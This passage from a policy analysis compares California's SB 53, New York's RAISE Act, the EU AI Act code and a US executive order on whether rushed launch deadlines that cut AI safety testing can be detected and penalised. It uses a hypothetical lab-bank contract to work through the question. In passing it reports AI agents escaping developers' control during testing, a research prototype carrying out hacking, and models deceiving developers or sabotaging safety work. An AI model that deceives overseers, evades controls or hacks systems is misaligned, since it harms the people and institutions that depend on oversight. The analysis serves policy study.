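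| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Commission can fine labs since August 2, 2026 | Since June 2, 2026 |
| Who owes the duty | Developers that train a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Nobody; labs can volunteer |
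| Main records | Safety framework, report on each model, summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus a statement of owners | Technical documentation; under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model | Results of government tests |
| When | Model report by release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Same, but serious incidents within 72 hours | Model report by release, with up to 15 business days' grace; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
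| Who sees them | The public sees the framework and model report; a state office sees the rest | Same | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get summaries | Federal agencies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle serious risks | No protection of its own | No retaliation against staff or contractors who report breaches | None known |

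SB 53 mostly holds labs to promises they wrote themselves. A lab's framework must describe how it reviews test results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. If a lab promises four weeks of testing in its framework, launching after two weeks breaks the law. The same launch may be legal if the lab promised only "appropriate" testing, so labs have a reason to keep their promises vague.

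Labs can also change the promises in their frameworks. A lab that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently relax a rule a week before a launch and explain the change three weeks after the launch.

The duty to keep records is narrow too. If a lab removes trade secrets or security details from a document it has to publish, it must keep the full information for five years. The duty doesn't clearly cover a test log or an email that the lab never planned to publish.

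SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in may not have been one. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

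California's protection for whistleblowers is stronger. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks, who can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If the lab punishes an employee who shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger. A tester who only thinks that two more weeks of testing would have been wise might not qualify, and an outside evaluator such as METR isn't an employee.

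New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Privately held labs will have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. That could reveal which cloud companies and investors have a large stake, though not what they asked the lab for. The state can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require labs to report testing times without a new statute. The act lets a lab argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, so it could blame a customer's deadline, but the customer would still owe nothing under the act.

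The EU's code comes closest to covering the launch decision itself. A lab that signs it must explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model, and describe the access and resources its evaluators had. An official might learn, for example, that testers had eight days, when the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code also commits labs to a safety framework that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). It doesn't specifically require them to report the deadline they were trying to meet.

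The US order could affect a release schedule more directly, because the government may want access to the model for "up to 30 days". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises labs to consider whether their release timelines should allow for this. But the access period could overlap with the lab's own testing, and it has no minimum length. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

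The order rules out mandatory licensing, but labs still have reasons to cooperate. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can learn little about how it works.

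### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

State AI laws still stood in early December 2026, though the federal government had been trying to limit them for a year. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not the testing of advanced models. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone.

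A House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A general duty of care would be closer to Australia's primary duty than anything in SB 53, because a lab could breach it without breaking any promise the lab had made. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow.

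SB 53 also gives way to federal law, and to any contract between a lab and a federal agency that strictly conflicts with it. A delivery date would rarely create such a conflict, since the lab could usually meet the date and still publish its report, but a secrecy clause might.

### Complaints and investigations so far

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had launched it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026,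 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test for such independence.

A court would have trouble settling this dispute, because the company that wrote the rule is also explaining what the rule meant. The Midas Project's later complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with SB 53 and the EU code. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and noted that it had tested the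 models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

Neither complaint alleges that a deadline caused the omission. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue, and his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and failed to follow its own policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents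 more than 80 times during testing. The allegation about speed concerns the company's culture, not the date of a particular launch.

The dispute over documents is more relevant to deadlines. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Messages to outsiders are unlikely to show why staff restarted the hacking tests on July 7, or whether anyone was trying to meet a date. In August, a group of state attorneys general led by Iowa's had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In their letter, they fault OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A preservation demand can stop a company from deleting messages, but it can't produce records of decisions that nobody wrote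 down.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, than the research prototype that did most of the hacking.

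### One launch under each law

Suppose an AI lab signs a contract in January 2027 to supply a bank with a model that can manage its customers' accounts. The lab has to deliver by June 1 and will lose $2 million for each week it is late. Its chief executive announces June 1 as the public launch date. The testing team asks for 30 working days, from April 19 to May 28. Training then overruns by three weeks, but the lab keeps the launch date, so the team gets only 15 days. By the end, the team's log lists 12 of 40 planned tests as unfinished. The head of testing objects in writing on May 27, and the chief executive overrules her.

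In Australian transport, the bank would be the customer, and the chief executive would be both scheduler and executive. The testers would be the drivers, and their log would be the work diary.

The bank has no duty over the lab's testing under any of the four regimes. It might also escape blame under a version of the Australian law, where blame depends on what a customer ought to have known. In January the bank could not have known that training would overrun or how many tests the model would need. The result would be different if the lab had warned the bank in May and the bank had insisted on June 1.

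The chief executive faces no personal fine for the launch. New York requires a lab to name a contact person, but that person only has to answer the regulator's questions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee's members don't necessarily face penalties for approving a rushed launch.

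The late-delivery clause is legal under all four regimes. It matters in California only if it leads the lab to break its own framework. Even then, breaking the framework could cost the lab less than delivering late, because a week's delay costs $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a violation. In the EU, by contrast, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion for a company with annual sales of $67.8 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026.

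| Regime | Reaches the bank? | Reaches the chief executive? | Reaches the late-delivery clause? | Would its records reveal the effect of the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No personal fine | Only if the lab breaks its own framework | Probably not |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No personal fine | Same as California | Probably not, unless the state adds requirements |
| EU | No | No personal fine | Only if the lab fails to assess or reduce serious risks | Partly: the testers' time, but perhaps not the reason |
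| US order | No | No | No | No |
| Australian transport law, by analogy | Yes, if the bank should have known | Yes | Yes | Often, if investigators compare several records |

California's model report would give the June 1 release date and summarise the tests and their results. The lab could truthfully report this without mentioning the bank or the 15 lost days. If the lab implied that its staff had finished all 40 tests, Attorney General Bonta could sue over a misleading statement, but only if he learned about the 12 unfinished tests. The head of testing could tell him if she had reason to believe that the launch broke the framework or created a specific and substantial danger.

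The government would not get its full 30 days before June 1 either, because it would need the model by May 2, about a week before training ended.

### Records that would show what the date did

To find out whether the date drove this launch, an investigator would need several records that none of the four regimes clearly requires:

- the planned launch date and every change to it, with the name of the person who made the change, the reason, and any contract or announcement that depends on the date
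- the time testers asked for and the time they got with each version of the model
- the test plan from before testing began, and every test that staff later shortened, dropped or left unfinished
- written objections, who overruled them and why
- the version used for each test and the version customers received, with a saved copy of both

Staff would have to make these records as events happen, because the order of events is often the best evidence of whether a deadline caused a cut. If the team dropped the 12 tests on May 11, the day after it finally got the model, and gave the launch date as the reason, the launch date probably caused the cut. It probably wasn't the cause if the team had dropped them in March because an earlier model had passed them easily.

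A test log can be false, so investigators would need other evidence to check it against. The lab's computers record when each automated test started and stopped. Outside evaluators know when their access began, and the bank has its own copy of the contract. If the log shows a test finishing on May 26 but the computer records show it crashing on May 20, somebody has to explain the difference.

These records could show that someone set a date and that a safety step suffered because of it, which are the first two findings needed to blame a deadline. The saved copy would help with the hardest finding, whether the missing step would have caught the problem. After a failure, another team could run the 12 tests on the version the lab released and see whether they find the fault.

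### Limits of the transport comparison

AI testing has no agreed limits like the legal ones on speed and driving hours, which let anyone with a map check a delivery time. The EU code's 20 business days come closest, but that may be too long for a minor update and too short for a model with new abilities. Labs might also treat a legal minimum as all the testing they need.

A lab's own testing plan could partly replace a fixed limit. Before seeing any results, staff would decide which tests a model needs, and the lab would have to justify dropping any of them later. A lab could get around this by writing a minimal plan, so an external evaluator should review the plan before testing starts.

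Most AI launch dates also seem to come from inside the lab. The transport company and its customer are usually separate businesses, but a lab's chief executive can choose the date, control the testing budget and approve the launch. Copying the Australian duties on customers would therefore achieve less than copying the due diligence duty on executives. The chief executive in the example would have to check that 15 days were enough instead of relying on a colleague's assurance, as the managing director of Connect Logistics did.

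Connecting an AI failure to a missing test is harder than connecting a crash to a tired driver. Australian courts partly avoid that problem by fining companies for creating a risk, even if nobody has been hurt, and a law on AI testing could allow the same. But a judge would still need some way to decide how much testing was enough, which is much harder than checking a lorry driver's hours against the legal limit.

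There are only a handful of large AI labs, so an inspector could examine every major launch, which would be impossible with lorry trips.

### Cost, box-ticking and rivals

Lawmakers have already tried to keep costs low. SB 53 is "very light-touch", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. The extra records would take little staff time, since logging 40 tests at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours per launch. Lawyers would cost more because every entry could later become evidence, but a company with at least $500 million in revenue can afford them.

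Box-ticking is a more serious danger, as the audits that Connect Logistics passed show. A log of objections could make things worse if it leads managers to tell staff to raise concerns only by phone. Inspectors could choose launches at random, compare the log with computer records and interview testers privately. Paperwork that a company ignores can still be used as evidence against it later, as Connect's manual was.

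The argument about rivals has influenced US policy. Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the June order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could also delay customers' access to new models.

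Both concerns are good arguments against a long compulsory wait, especially if foreign labs don't have to observe it. They are much weaker against records, because writing down why a date changed doesn't postpone the launch. The records are meant to make executives less willing to overrule testers, which might slow a lab indirectly. Publishing a planned launch date could help competitors, so labs should be able to file it confidentially, as they already do with California's summaries of internal risk.
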